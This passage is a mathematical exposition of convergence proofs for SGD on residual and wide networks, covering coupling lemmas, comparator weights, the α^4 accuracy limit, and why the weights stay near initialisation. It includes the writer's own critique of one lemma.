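$$\mathrm{out}(x)=\mathrm{out}_1(x)+A\,\sigma\big((V^{(0)}+V)(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\big).$$

From here on, $W$ and $V$ denote the changes that training makes to the initial weights $W^{(0)}$ and $V^{(0)}$, so both start at zero. The entries of $W^{(0)}$, $V^{(0)}$ and $A$ are independent normal variables with standard deviations $\sigma_w$, $\sigma_v/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt m$, respectively. SGD trains $W$ and $V$ and keeps $A$ fixed.

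The labels come from a target function

$$H(x)=F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x)).$$

The base signal $F$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ numbers, and $G$ maps these to $k$ others. Each output of $F$ is a sum of $p_F$ terms of the form $a\,\varphi(\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $\varphi$ is smooth, $|a|\le1$ and $w$ has length $1/\sqrt2$. $G$ has the same form with $p_G$ terms. In the simplest version of the theorem, $x$ and $F(x)$ both have length 1. Because $\alpha$ is small, $F$ accounts for most of the label, and the more complicated composite signal $G(F(x))$ accounts for the rest.

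The complexity of a smooth function $\varphi(z)=\sum_i c_iz^i$ is

$$\mathfrak C(\varphi)=C^*\sum_i(i+1)\,|c_i| ,$$

where $C^*$ is a large constant, for example $10^4$. Let $\mathfrak C(F)$ and $\mathfrak C(G)$ be the largest complexities among the terms of $F$ and $G$, and let $c_F=k\,p_F\,\mathfrak C(F)$ and $c_G=k\,p_G\,\mathfrak C(G)$. These two numbers determine how many examples SGD needs and how small the error can get. The required width depends on a much larger measure, which multiplies $|c_i|$ by at least $(C^*)^i$. For $\varphi(z)=z^3$ and $C^*=10^4$, the complexity is 40,000, but the measure for the width is at least $10^{12}$.

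Theorem 1 applies if $\alpha$ is below about $1/c_G$ and the width is above some polynomial in $1/\alpha$ and the complexities. Take any target error $\varepsilon$ between about $(\alpha c_G)^4$ and 1. Then, ignoring logarithms, SGD with suitable learning rates and

$$T\approx\frac{c_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps satisfies, with high probability,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E_x\,\|H(x)-\mathrm{out}_t(x)\|^2\le O(\varepsilon),$$

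where $\mathrm{out}_t$ is the network after $t$ steps. If the labels do not follow such a function exactly, $\varepsilon$ also has to be at least as large as the error of the best function of this form.

Every step uses a fresh example, so $T$ is also the number of examples. $T$ depends on the complexity of $F$ but not on that of $G$ or $G(F(x))$. If the outputs of $F$ are linear functions of $d$ input variables with complexity of order $\sqrt d$, then $T$ is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, even if $G$ is a polynomial of degree ten.

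The guarantee is for the average over all steps, so it holds for a network from a randomly chosen step but not necessarily for the last one. A network that learned $F$ perfectly and ignored $G$ would have a squared error of order $\alpha^2$. To reach order $\alpha^4$, SGD must also learn most of the composite signal.

### Coupling in the first hidden layer

The proof works with radii $\tau_w\approx c_F$ for $W$ and $\tau_v\approx\alpha c_G$ for $V$. The radius $\tau_w$ is at least 1, while $\tau_v$ is small because $\alpha$ is. Let $D_1$ be the current activation pattern of the first hidden layer and $D_1^{(0)}$ its pattern at initialisation:

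$$D_1=\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbf 1\big[(W^{(0)}+W)(x,1)\ge0\big],\qquad D_1^{(0)}=\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbf 1\big[W^{(0)}(x,1)\ge0\big].$$

The coupling lemma (Lemma C.1) consists of seven bounds, (a) to (g). Each is meant to hold with high probability for a given input $x$, simultaneously for all $W$ and $V$ with spectral norms up to $\tau_w$ and $\tau_v$.

The first bound limits the sign changes:

$$\text{(a)}\quad\|D_1-D_1^{(0)}\|_0\le O\big((\tau_w/\sigma_w)^{2/3}\,m^{2/3}\big).$$

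The sign-change lemma for a single layer estimates the share of units whose inputs change sign during training. At initialisation, these inputs form a vector of length about $\sigma_w\sqrt m$ across the layer, and training changes this vector by at most about $\tau_w$. The relative change is therefore $\rho=\tau_w/(\sigma_w\sqrt m)$, and the share of units that change sign is of order $\rho^{2/3}$. With $\tau_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=m^{-1/4}$, this share is of order $m^{-1/6}$, or 1% at a width of $10^{12}$ if we ignore constants.

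The next bound shows that the starting weights contribute almost nothing to the output, even with the current pattern:

$$\text{(b)}\quad\|AD_1W^{(0)}(x,1)\|\le\widetilde O\big(\tau_w\,\rho^{1/3}\big).$$

The proof splits $D_1$ into the initial pattern and the flipped units. With the initial pattern, $A$ is independent of the vector it multiplies, so its random entries largely cancel and each output is only of order $\sigma_w$. The flipped units form a sparse vector of length at most about $\tau_w$, which $A$ shrinks by a factor of about $\rho^{1/3}$. Within the permitted ranges of $\sigma_w$ and $\tau_w$, the flipped units contribute more.

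In the example with $m=10^{12}$, the hidden layer's output at initialisation has length about 1,000 but contributes only about 0.001 to each output of the network. The flipped units can contribute up to about 0.1, ignoring logarithms. The trained change $W$ alters the layer's inputs by a vector of length about 1, yet it can shift the output by order 1 because training can align it with the rows of $A$.

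It follows that $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ is close to $AD_1W(x,1)$, which contains only the trained part of the weights. The starting weights matter because they decide which units are on. Since $A$ has a spectral norm of order 1, this also bounds the size of the first layer's contribution:

$$\text{(c)}\quad\|\mathrm{out}_1(x)\|\le O(\tau_w).$$

### Coupling when the input is itself trained

For the second hidden layer, let $D_2$ be the current pattern and $D_2^{(0)}$ the pattern that the starting weights $V^{(0)}$ would produce for the same input:

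$$D_2=\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbf 1\big[(V^{(0)}+V)(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\ge0\big],\qquad D_2^{(0)}=\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbf 1\big[V^{(0)}(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\ge0\big].$$

Even $D_2^{(0)}$ changes during training, because it uses the current value of $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$. This is essential for learning the composite signal, because $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ is close to zero at initialisation and a pattern fixed then would carry almost no information about $F(x)$.

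The number of flips between these two patterns satisfies

$$\text{(d)}\quad\|D_2-D_2^{(0)}\|_0\le O\big((\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{2/3}\,m\big).$$

Since the entries of $V^{(0)}$ have standard deviation $\sigma_v/\sqrt m$, the relative length of the move is $\tau_v/\sigma_v$, without a factor $\sqrt m$. Widening the layer therefore reduces the share of flipped units only if $\sigma_v$ also grows. Allen-Zhu and Li allow $\sigma_v$ up to about $m^{3/8}$. With $\tau_v=0.1$ and $\sigma_v=100$, the share is of order 1%.

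The sign-change lemma assumes that the input is fixed before the starting weights are drawn. That is true of $x$ but not of $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$. SGD backpropagates through the second hidden layer to compute the gradient for $W$, so the trained $W$ depends on $V^{(0)}$, and so does $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$. Training might therefore produce inputs for which $V^{(0)}$ has unusually many units near zero.

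The proof rules this out by proving the bound for every possible vector $z=(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)$. Rescaling $z$ changes no signs, so unit vectors are enough. A net of points covers all unit vectors in $k+1$ dimensions, and the sign-change lemma applies to each point with failure probability $e^{-\Omega(m^{2/3})}$. If $z$ is near a net point $z_i$, the difference $V^{(0)}(z-z_i)$ is a short vector added to the units' inputs, and the lemma already covers all such additions.

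For $k=10$, $m=10^{12}$ and spacing $m^{-2}$, the net has roughly $10^{269}$ points, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 620. The exponent in the failure probability is of order $m^{2/3}=10^8$, so the failure probability summed over all points is still negligible. Without the factorisation $U=VA$, the second layer's input would have $m$ entries. The logarithm of the number of points would then exceed $m$, and the argument would fail.

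The second layer's starting weights also contribute little to the output:

$$\text{(e)}\quad\|AD_2V^{(0)}(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\|\le\widetilde O\big(\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3}\big)\,\big(\|\mathrm{out}_1(x)\|+1\big).$$

The proof uses the same argument as for the first layer, then another net over $z$. At each point of the net, the bound fails with probability $e^{-\Omega(k\log^2m)}$, which is small enough for a union bound over all $e^{O(k\log m)}$ points.

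Adding the trained part $V$ gives a bound on everything the second layer contributes:

$$\text{(g)}\quad\|AD_2(V^{(0)}+V)(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\|\le\widetilde O(\tau_v)\,\big(\|\mathrm{out}_1(x)\|+1\big).$$

The remaining bound concerns how the second layer responds to a change in its input. It replaces the vector $(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)$ in (e) by an arbitrary vector, while the pattern stays the same:

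$$\text{(f)}\quad\|AD_2V^{(0)}\|_2\le\widetilde O\big(\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3}\big).$$

Allen-Zhu and Li present this as a by-product of the proof of (e), but that proof supports it only in the direction of $(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)$. A unit that flips has an input near zero for this vector, but its response to a perpendicular vector still has the usual size of about $\sigma_v/\sqrt m$. An adversary who sees all the random weights can therefore choose to flip only those near-zero units whose responses to the perpendicular vector add up.

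With $\tau_v=0.1$ and $\sigma_v=100$, the stated bound is 0.01 up to logarithms, but an adversarial choice of nearby weights can reach about 0.5. Multiplying the norms of $A$ and $V^{(0)}$ restricted to the flipped units gives a worst-case bound of order $\sigma_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{2/3}=\tau_v^{2/3}\sigma_v^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. I see no evidence that SGD reaches such adversarial weights, but a lemma about all nearby weights must hold for them too. The gap affects the size of the final error.

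### Building a comparator from random half-spaces

The next step constructs comparator weights $W^*$ and $V^*$ that reproduce $F$ and $\alpha G$. Since the starting weights contribute almost nothing, the comparator only has to satisfy

$$AD_1^{(0)}W^*(x,1)\approx F(x),\qquad AD_2^{(0)}V^*(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\approx\alpha\,G(\mathrm{out}_1(x)).$$

Lemma C.2 provides such weights with Frobenius norms $\|W^*\|_F\le\tau_w/10$ and $\|V^*\|_F\le\tau_v/10$. These weights depend on the random initialisation and the target function, so SGD cannot compute them, but the proof only requires that they exist.

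At first sight the task looks impossible, because the patterns are random and contain no information about $F$. The solution is a lemma from Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang that turns indicators into functions. Let $w$ be a standard normal vector and let $x$ and $w_1$ be unit vectors. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\langle w,x\rangle\ge0]$ only records on which side of a random plane $x$ lies. But for a suitable function $h$, the weighted average over all such planes is close to any given smooth function of $\langle w_1,x\rangle$:

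$$\mathbb E_w\big[\mathbf 1[\langle w,x\rangle\ge0]\;h(\langle w,w_1\rangle)\big]\approx\varphi(\langle w_1,x\rangle).$$

Only the plane spanned by $x$ and $w_1$ matters here. Write $s=\langle w_1,x\rangle$ and $u=\langle w,x\rangle$. Then

$$\langle w,w_1\rangle=su+\sqrt{1-s^2}\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables. To reproduce $\varphi(s)=s$, choose $h(a)=\sqrt{2\pi}\,a$. The part with $v$ averages to zero, and the rest gives

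$$\sqrt{2\pi}\;s\;\mathbb E\big[u\,\mathbf 1[u\ge0]\big]=s .$$

For $\varphi(s)=s^3$, we can use $h(a)=-\sqrt{2\pi}\,(a^3-3a)$. Averaging $a^3-3a$ over $v$ leaves $s^3(u^3-3u)$, and the average of $u^3-3u$ over $u$, with its value set to zero for negative $u$, is $-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The polynomials $a$ and $a^3-3a$ are Hermite polynomials, and each odd power of $s$ has a corresponding one, so a weighted sum of them handles a power series with odd terms. A constant term needs only a constant $h$, since the indicator has mean ½.

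Even powers need a different treatment. The indicator equals ½ plus half the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, and this sign reverses when $x$ is replaced by $-x$, so the average can only be a constant plus an odd function of $s$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang avoid this restriction by adding a random bias inside the indicator. Allen-Zhu and Li use no such bias, so they write each even power as $s$ times an odd power, such as $s^4=s\cdot s^3$. The extra factor $s$ is available because the weights of each unit already multiply the input.

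For one output and one term of the form $\varphi(\langle w_1,x\rangle)\langle w_2,x\rangle$, the comparator gives unit $j$ the weight vector

$$w_j^*=a_j\,h\big(\langle w_j^{(0)},w_1\rangle/\sigma_w\big)\,w_2 ,$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's output weight and $w_j^{(0)}$ its starting weight vector. The unit's contribution to the output contains $a_j$ a second time, and $a_j^2$ has mean $1/m$. The total is therefore an average over $m$ random half-spaces, and by concentration it is close to the expected value above. With several outputs, the contributions meant for other outputs contain products of two independent output weights, which average to zero.

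This construction shows why the theorem needs two measures of complexity. The squared norm $\|W^*\|_F^2$ is close to the mean of $h^2$, which is at most $\mathfrak C(\varphi)^2$, whatever the width. The largest value of $h$ is much greater, even though the proof cuts off the Hermite polynomials at large arguments. This maximum determines how many units the average needs before it is close to its expected value.

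For the cubic example without a cut-off, the mean of $h^2$ is $12\pi\approx37.7$, so $W^*$ has Frobenius norm about 6.1. At width $10^{12}$, the weight vector of a typical unit changes by only $6\times10^{-6}$. With $\sigma_w=m^{-1/4}$, individual starting weights have size $10^{-3}$.

The approximation for $V^*$ must hold for every possible $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$, which requires another net over the second layer's inputs. Moving an input $z$ slightly flips few units, so the approximation at each point of the net carries over to nearby vectors.

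SGD's gradients use the current patterns, so the comparator must also work with $D_1$ and $D_2$. Coupling shows that it does:

$$AD_1W^*(x,1)\approx F(x),\qquad AD_2V^*(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\approx\alpha\,G(\mathrm{out}_1(x)).$$

In the first layer, replacing the pattern adds an error of the same order as the bound in (b). With $\tau_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=m^{-1/4}$, this error is $m^{-1/12}$, ignoring logarithms. The proof requires the error to be at most about $\alpha^2$, so for $\alpha=0.1$ the width must be at least about $10^{24}$. Choosing $\sigma_w$ close to $m^{-1/8}$, the best value the lemma permits for $\tau_w=1$, lowers this to about $10^{16}$. In the second layer, the error is of order $\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3}$, which is at most $\tau_v^2$ if $\sigma_v\ge1/\tau_v^2$.

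### Why each step approaches the comparator

For a convex loss, the negative gradient has a non-negative inner product with the direction towards a minimiser. The loss here is not convex, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove a similar inequality for the direction towards the comparator.

Suppose the weights change by small amounts in the direction $(W',V')$. To first order, the output then changes in proportion to

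$$AD_1W'(x,1)+AD_2V'(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)+AD_2(V^{(0)}+V)\big(AD_1W'(x,1),\,0\big).$$

The part with $V'$ is the direct effect of changing the second layer. A change in the first layer affects the output both through the skip connection and by altering the second layer's input.

Now take the direction towards the comparator, $W'=W^*-W$ and $V'=V^*-V$. The comparator reproduces $F(x)$, while $AD_1W(x,1)$ is close to $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$, so

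$$AD_1(W^*-W)(x,1)\approx F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1(x).$$

In the same way, since $AD_2V(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)$ is close to the second layer's whole contribution, $\mathrm{out}(x)-\mathrm{out}_1(x)$,

$$AD_2(V^*-V)(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\approx\alpha\,G(\mathrm{out}_1(x))-\big(\mathrm{out}(x)-\mathrm{out}_1(x)\big).$$

When these are added, $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ cancels. The sum is $F(x)+\alpha G(\mathrm{out}_1(x))-\mathrm{out}(x)$, which differs from the network's error $e=H(x)-\mathrm{out}(x)$ only because $G$ acts on $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. The full first-order change is therefore $e+\mathrm{Err}$, with

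$$\mathrm{Err}\approx\alpha\big(G(\mathrm{out}_1(x))-G(F(x))\big)+AD_2(V^{(0)}+V)\big(F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1(x),\,0\big).$$

Suppose the labels are exact, so $y=H(x)$. The gradient of the loss $\tfrac12\|y-\mathrm{out}(x)\|^2$ then satisfies

$$\big\langle\nabla\mathrm{loss},\,(W-W^*,\,V-V^*)\big\rangle=\langle e,\,e+\mathrm{Err}\rangle\ge\tfrac12\|e\|^2-\tfrac12\|\mathrm{Err}\|^2 .$$

The last step uses only the inequality $\langle e,\mathrm{Err}\rangle \ge -\tfrac12\|e\|^2-\tfrac12\|\mathrm{Err}\|^2$. As long as the network's error exceeds $\mathrm{Err}$, a small enough gradient descent step brings the weights closer to the comparator. Inexact labels also subtract a multiple of $\|H(x)-y\|^2$ from the bound.

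Claim C.6 bounds the error term. For $\|F(x)\|=1$, and up to logarithms, it gives

$$\mathbb E\|\mathrm{Err}\|^2\le O(\tau_v^2)\;\mathbb E\|e\|^2+O(\tau_v^4).$$

Since $\tau_v$ is small, the part proportional to $\mathbb E\|e\|^2$ only slightly reduces the guaranteed progress. The other part does not shrink as the network improves, and it limits the final accuracy.

The two trained layers interact in this calculation because $V$ multiplies the current value of $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$, which depends on the trained $W$. In the linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel, $V$ would multiply the value at initialisation instead. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang had already analysed products of trained weights in a three-layer network without skip connections. Their theorem needed noise in the weights, weight decay and an explicit regulariser, while the residual network's theorem needs only plain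 SGD.

### Adding up the steps

Let $e_t$ and $\mathrm{Err}_t$ be the two errors on the example of step $t$, and measure the distance to the comparator by

$$\Phi_t=\frac{\|W_t-W^*\|_F^2}{2\eta_w}+\frac{\|V_t-V^*\|_F^2}{2\eta_v},$$

where $\eta_w$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates of the two layers. Expanding the squares after one SGD step gives

$$\Phi_t-\Phi_{t+1}=\big\langle\nabla\mathrm{loss}_t,\,(W_t-W^*,\,V_t-V^*)\big\rangle-\frac{\eta_w}2\|\nabla_W\mathrm{loss}_t\|_F^2-\frac{\eta_v}2\|\nabla_V\mathrm{loss}_t\|_F^2 .$$

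The squared gradients account for the length of the step. The gradient for $W$ has a norm of at most order $\|e_t\|$, provided $\sigma_v$ is not much larger than $1/\tau_v^2$. The gradient for $V$ is at most of order $\tau_w\|e_t\|$, because it contains the factor $(\mathrm{out}_1(x_t),1)$. Allen-Zhu and Li choose $\eta_v=\eta_w(\tau_v/\tau_w)^2$, which makes the larger gradient for $V$ harmless. For small $\eta_w$, the two squared gradients together use up at most a quarter of $\|e_t\|^2$. Hence

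$$\Phi_t-\Phi_{t+1}\ge\tfrac14\|e_t\|^2-\tfrac12\|\mathrm{Err}_t\|^2 .$$

Adding these inequalities for $t=0,\dots,T-1$ makes all the intermediate distances cancel. The left side becomes $\Phi_0-\Phi_T$, which is at most $\Phi_0$ since $\Phi_T$ cannot be negative. The errors over the whole of training therefore cannot add up to much more than the starting distance allows:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|e_t\|^2\le4\,\Phi_0+2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\mathrm{Err}_t\|^2 .$$

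Both $W$ and $V$ start at zero, so $\Phi_0$ depends only on the comparator's size. With $\|W^*\|_F\le\tau_w/10$, $\|V^*\|_F\le\tau_v/10$ and the chosen ratio of learning rates, each layer contributes at most $\tau_w^2/(200\,\eta_w)$. Because each example is new, the expected value of $\|e_t\|^2$ is the expected squared error on the whole population. Taking expectations and using the bound on $\mathrm{Err}$ gives

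$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|H(x)-\mathrm{out}_t(x)\|^2\le O\!\left(\frac{\tau_w^2}{\eta_wT}+\tau_v^4\right).$$

With $\eta_w$ of order $\varepsilon$, the first term is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$T\ge\frac{\tau_w^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Since $\tau_w$ is about $c_F$, this is the number of steps in the theorem. For $\tau_w=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 250,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Up to logarithmic factors, a wider network needs no more examples, because the comparator's norm does not grow with width.

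For the sum alone, a constant learning rate and only about $\tau_w^2/\varepsilon$ steps would suffice. The smaller rate keeps random fluctuations from moving the weights outside the radii, where coupling no longer applies. A separate part of the proof shows that the weights stay inside.

### Why the guarantee stops at $\alpha^4$

The remaining error comes from the first hidden layer, which the proof can only show to be within about $\alpha$ of $F$. Rearranging the definitions gives

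$$\mathrm{out}_1(x)-F(x)=\big(\mathrm{out}(x)-H(x)\big)-\big(\mathrm{out}(x)-\mathrm{out}_1(x)\big)+\alpha\,G(F(x)).$$

Even if the network's output is perfect, so that $\mathrm{out}(x)=H(x)$, the other two terms, the second layer's contribution and the composite signal it should represent, can each be of order $\alpha$. The loss depends only on the sum of the layers' contributions, so the first layer can take over part of the composite signal while the second layer compensates.

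Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $G(z)=z^3$ and $F(x)=1$, so the target is 1.1. If the first layer outputs 1.1 and the second adds nothing, the network matches the target exactly. But the comparator's second layer acts on the current $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$, so it produces $0.1\times1.1^3\approx0.133$ instead of 0.1, an error of 0.033 in the direction used to measure progress.

In general, a mistake of order $\alpha$ in $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ changes $\alpha G(\mathrm{out}_1(x))$ by order $\alpha^2$. The second layer's response to the same mistake is of order $\tau_v\alpha$, which is $\alpha^2$ if we treat the complexities as constants. $\mathrm{Err}$ is then of order $\alpha^2$, and its square is of order $\alpha^4$. Once the network's squared error has fallen to order $\alpha^4$, the inner product with the distance to the comparator may no longer be positive, so the proof cannot guarantee further progress.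 Increasing the width $m$ does not help, because neither contribution to $\mathrm{Err}$ depends on it.

The estimate for the second layer's response relies on bound (f) for $AD_2V^{(0)}$, which the proof does not establish in the direction needed. Under the worst-case bound, the second layer may multiply the mistake by about $\tau_v^{2/3}\sigma_v^{1/3}$ rather than $\tau_v$. A smaller $\sigma_v$ reduces this factor but increases the other coupling errors, which are of order $\tau_v^{4/3}\sigma_v^{-1/3}$. Choosing $\sigma_v=\tau_v^{-1/2}$ balances the two at order $\tau_v^{3/2}$. The rest of the proof then works with a final error of order $\alpha^3$ instead of $\alpha^4$.

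Ignoring constants, for $\alpha=0.1$ this means 0.001 instead of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for a network that learns only $F$. SGD therefore still provably learns most of the composite signal. The original $\alpha^4$ would follow if training moved the weights of all units by similar amounts, because far fewer units could then flip. The proof does not establish this condition because it bounds only the total size of $V$.

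Training the layers one after the other would not give the same result as training them jointly. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that if the first layer were trained alone and then frozen, it could be wrong by an amount of order $\alpha$ that depends on $x$ in a complicated way. The second layer receives only $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ and may be unable to compute the correction from it. In joint training, the first layer keeps receiving gradients from the whole network's error, so it can help remove errors that the second layer cannot.

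*Backward Feature Correction* (2020), a follow-up by the same two researchers, removes the limit on accuracy. It shows that, with enough examples, joint training can bring the first layer arbitrarily close to $F$, so the final error can also become arbitrarily small. It also allows the label to be a single number that combines the components of $F(x)$ and $G(F(x))$. The earlier label, $F(x)+\alpha G(F(x))$, reveals every component of $F(x)$ to within about $\alpha$, so the first layer can learn $F$ almost directly.

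*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that SGD can train residual networks one layer at a time on label hierarchies of any depth, where the labels provide the intermediate steps. Each example has many labels. Those at the lowest level are simple functions of the input, and every other label is a simple function of labels lower in the hierarchy. The algorithm does not require each label's level as input. According to Daniely, networks of logarithmic depth could compute all the target functions in earlier results of this kind, whereas some of these hierarchies require polynomial depth.

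## Why the weights stay near their starting values

The convergence proofs use induction over the training steps to prove both that the loss falls and that the weights stay near initialisation, because each claim depends on the other. The induction needs a bound on the weights' total movement that is smaller than the radius around initialisation within which the argument for the falling loss holds.

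### Induction over the steps

After $t$ steps of gradient descent from starting weights $W_0$,

$$W_t-W_0=-\eta\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\nabla F(W_s).$$

The right-hand side contains gradients only at $W_0,\dots,W_{t-1}$. If all of these lie within distance $\tau$ of $W_0$, the gradient bounds hold at each of them and limit the length of the sum. If that length is below $\tau$, then $W_t$ also lies within distance $\tau$ of $W_0$.

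For the result to hold for training of any length, the bound on the sum of the step lengths must not grow with $t$. The gradients must therefore shrink fast enough to keep the sum bounded. Steps of length 1, ½, ⅓ and so on cover a distance of about 14 after a million steps and would eventually leave any ball. Steps of length 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on never cover more than 10.

Taking more steps does not by itself increase the induction's failure probability, because the gradient bounds hold for all weights within the radius on a single event of the random initialisation. Fresh examples do increase it, because the coupling lemma of Allen-Zhu and Li covers one input at a time. Each new example is independent of the starting weights, so the lemma applies to each one and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the individual ones. With $q=2\times10^{-21}$ per example, the total for 250,000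 examples is at most $5\times10^{-16}$.

### Geometric decay

For a network with $k$ outputs, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song give the output weights variance $1/k$, so within the radius the squared gradient norm lies between $c\,\delta m/(kn^2)$ and $C\,Lnm/k$ times the loss. Each step multiplies the loss by at most $1-a$, where $a$ is of order $\eta\delta m/(kn^2)$. The upper bound on the gradient norm is proportional to $\sqrt F$, which shrinks by a factor of at most $1-a/2$ per step. With $F_0$ for the initial loss, the total length of all the steps is therefore at most

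$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{CLnmF_0}{k}}\;\sum_{s\ge0}\Big(1-\frac a2\Big)^s=\eta\sqrt{\frac{CLnmF_0}{k}}\cdot\frac2a=O\!\left(\frac{n^2\sqrt{LnkF_0}}{\delta\sqrt m}\right).$$

The step size cancels because halving $\eta$ makes each step half as long but doubles the number of steps needed. The width remains in the denominator, so a network a hundred times as wide moves at most a tenth as far.

The network's initial outputs are at most logarithmic in $m$, so $F_0$ is at most of order $n\log^2m$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song bound each layer's movement separately, which removes the factor $\sqrt L$, and obtain the bound $n^3\sqrt k\log m/(\delta\sqrt m)$.

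This estimate is wasteful, because it combines the largest gradient the bounds allow with the slowest decay they allow. These cannot occur together, since a large gradient makes the loss fall faster. Under the conditions of the proof, each step lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac12\eta\|\nabla F\|_F^2$. Write $\mu=c\,\delta m/(kn^2)$ for the factor in the lower gradient bound. Then

$$\sqrt{F_t}-\sqrt{F_{t+1}}\;\ge\;\frac{F_t-F_{t+1}}{2\sqrt{F_t}}\;\ge\;\frac{\eta\|\nabla F\|_F^2}{4\sqrt{F_t}}\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt\mu}4\;\eta\|\nabla F\|_F .$$

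Every unit of distance the weights travel thus lowers $\sqrt F$ by at least $\sqrt\mu/4$. Since $\sqrt F$ starts at $\sqrt{F_0}$ and cannot become negative, they travel at most $4\sqrt{F_0/\mu}$, which is of order $n\sqrt{kF_0}/\sqrt{\delta m}$.

For 1,000 examples, $\delta=0.1$ and one output, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the per-layer bound on the distance is $10^{10}/\sqrt m$ and the sharper bound is $10^5/\sqrt m$. Keeping the distance below 1 therefore takes a width of $10^{20}$ by the per-layer bound and $10^{10}$ by the sharper one. In the theorem for plain networks, the sharper bound would lower the sufficient width from $n^{24}L^{12}/\delta^8$ to $n^{21}L^{12}/\delta^7$, which is still enormous.

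For SGD with batches of $b$ examples, the proof cannot guarantee that the loss falls during the first $T_0$ steps, where $T_0$ is of order $n^7L^2\log^2m/(b\delta^2)$. After that, the bound on $\sqrt F$ halves at least once every $2T_0$ steps, so the sum of all the $\sqrt{F_t}$ is still at most of order $T_0\sqrt{F_0}$. A batch gradient can also be $\sqrt{n/b}$ times as long as the bound for the full gradient. The resulting bound on the distance the weights move is of order $n^{3.5}\sqrt k\log m/(\delta\sqrt{bm})$, which is $\sqrt{n/b}$ times the bound for gradient descent. With 1,000 examples and one example per step, this factor is about 32. The true distance may well be smaller, because the bound adds up the lengths of all the steps even where random deviations in opposite directions cancel.

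### How a tiny change in each weight alters the output

A radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ can still leave room for learning. In a footnote, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song explain that it is large enough to change the outputs totally, because the individual starting weights are themselves only about $1/\sqrt m$ in size.

In a network with a million units per layer and one output, the last hidden layer receives a vector $h$ of length 1 and has standard normal output weights $B_j$. At initialisation the output is of order 1, because the contributions of different units have random signs and largely cancel.

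Adding a positive multiple of $bh^\top$ to the layer's weight matrix moves every active unit's input in the direction that raises the output. Here $b$ contains the output weights of the active units and zeros elsewhere. Its length is about $\sqrt{m/2}\approx707$, so a change of norm 0.0014 raises the output by 1. A typical starting weight also has size 0.0014, but the typical change in a single weight is $1.4\times10^{-9}$, one part in a million.

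An independent random change of the same size in every weight would alter the output by only about $10^{-6}$. The aligned change has a larger effect, by a factor of about 1,000 because the contributions of a million weights add up in each unit's input, and by another factor of 1,000 because the contributions of the units add up in the output. It flips only about 225 of the million units, so the activation pattern barely changes even though the change in the output is as large as the output.

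The rate $1/\sqrt m$ is also the smallest possible. Within the radius, changing the weights by $\tau$ in spectral norm moves the output by at most about $\tau L\sqrt{m/k}$, so if some output has to change by order 1, the weights must move by at least about $\sqrt k/(L\sqrt m)$.

### A budget of training time

The geometric argument works only if the loss falls by a fixed fraction per step. Cross-entropy does not fall this way near zero, because no finite weights bring it to zero. With a single weight $w$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$, gradient descent from $w=0$ in very small steps reaches $w\approx6.9$ after a training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) of 1,000 and $w\approx13.8$ after a training time of a million, and $w$ grows without bound as training continues.

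Frei and colleagues therefore limit the training time. The labels are $y=\pm1$, and the training loss is the average of $\log(1+e^{-yf_W(x)})$ over the training set. Let $p_t$ be the average probability that the network assigns to the wrong label after $t$ steps, i.e. the average of $1/(1+e^{yf_W(x)})$. Within the radius, the gradient for each layer has norm at most $C\sqrt m\,p_t$. They also assume that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and bounded output weights can separate the labels with a margin $\gamma$. This assumption gives a lower bound on the gradient, so each step lowers the loss by at least $c\,\eta m\gamma^4p_t^2$.

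The loss starts at some value $F_0$ and cannot become negative, so $\sum_tp_t^2\le F_0/(c\,\eta m\gamma^4)$. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the $p_t$ themselves is largest when they are all equal. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_tp_t\le\sqrt{T\sum_tp_t^2}$. After $T$ steps, each layer has therefore moved by at most

$$C\eta\sqrt m\,\sum_{t<T}p_t\;\le\;C'\,\frac{\sqrt{T\eta\,F_0}}{\gamma^2}.$$

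With high probability, $F_0$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log(n/q)}$. The weights stay within the radius as long as $T\eta$ is below a small constant times $\tau^2\gamma^4/\sqrt{\log(n/q)}$, so halving the radius cuts the permitted training time to a quarter.

The proof shows by induction that the weights stay within $\tau/2$ of their starting values. If all earlier points lie within $\tau/2$, the next one lies within $\tau$, because the learning rate is small enough that a single step covers at most $\tau/2$. The gradient bounds hold everywhere within $\tau$, so the summed estimate applies to the new point and places it within $\tau/2$.

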